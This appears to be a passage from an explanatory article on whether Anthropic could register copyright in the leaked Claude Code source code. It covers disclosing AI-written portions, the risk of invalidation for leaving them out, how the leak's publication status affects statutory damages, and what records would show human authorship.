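On the application, Anthropic could name itself as the author of its employees' work. It would have to disclose any AI-generated material that was more than trivial and exclude it from the claim. The Office accepts short descriptions and does not ask for a line-by-line account. Anthropic might claim "human-written source code and arrangement of files" and exclude "source code generated by AI." For a long program, applicants normally submit only the first and last 25 pages of source code, and they can black out trade secrets.

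Registration on those terms would probably be easy to get. The Office wrote in January 2026 that it had granted thousands of registrations for works created using AI. It would also have let Allen register his Photoshop edits.

Leaving Claude's role out of the application would be risky. A court can disregard a registration if the owner knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the application had it known. The Office's *Allen* brief cites a 2023 case in New Mexico in which a court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's material. Given its public statements, Anthropic would struggle to claim it didn't know that Claude wrote much of the program.

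Anthropic would also have to state on the application whether and when it published the work, so it would have to decide how to describe the leak. Calling the source code unpublished would help Anthropic against a fair-use defense. But the owner of an unpublished work cannot recover statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss, for infringement that began before registration. For a published work, the owner can still recover them by registering within three months of first publication.

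A registration would not settle which lines belong to Anthropic. If a defendant disputed this, the company would need records of who wrote what, such as the history of changes to each file, and the defendant could ask for the prompts. Anthropic's lawyers would then have to emphasize how much of Claude Code its engineers had written, although the company advertises that they need to write little code. Ball suggests that Anthropic may prefer not to pursue such a case.
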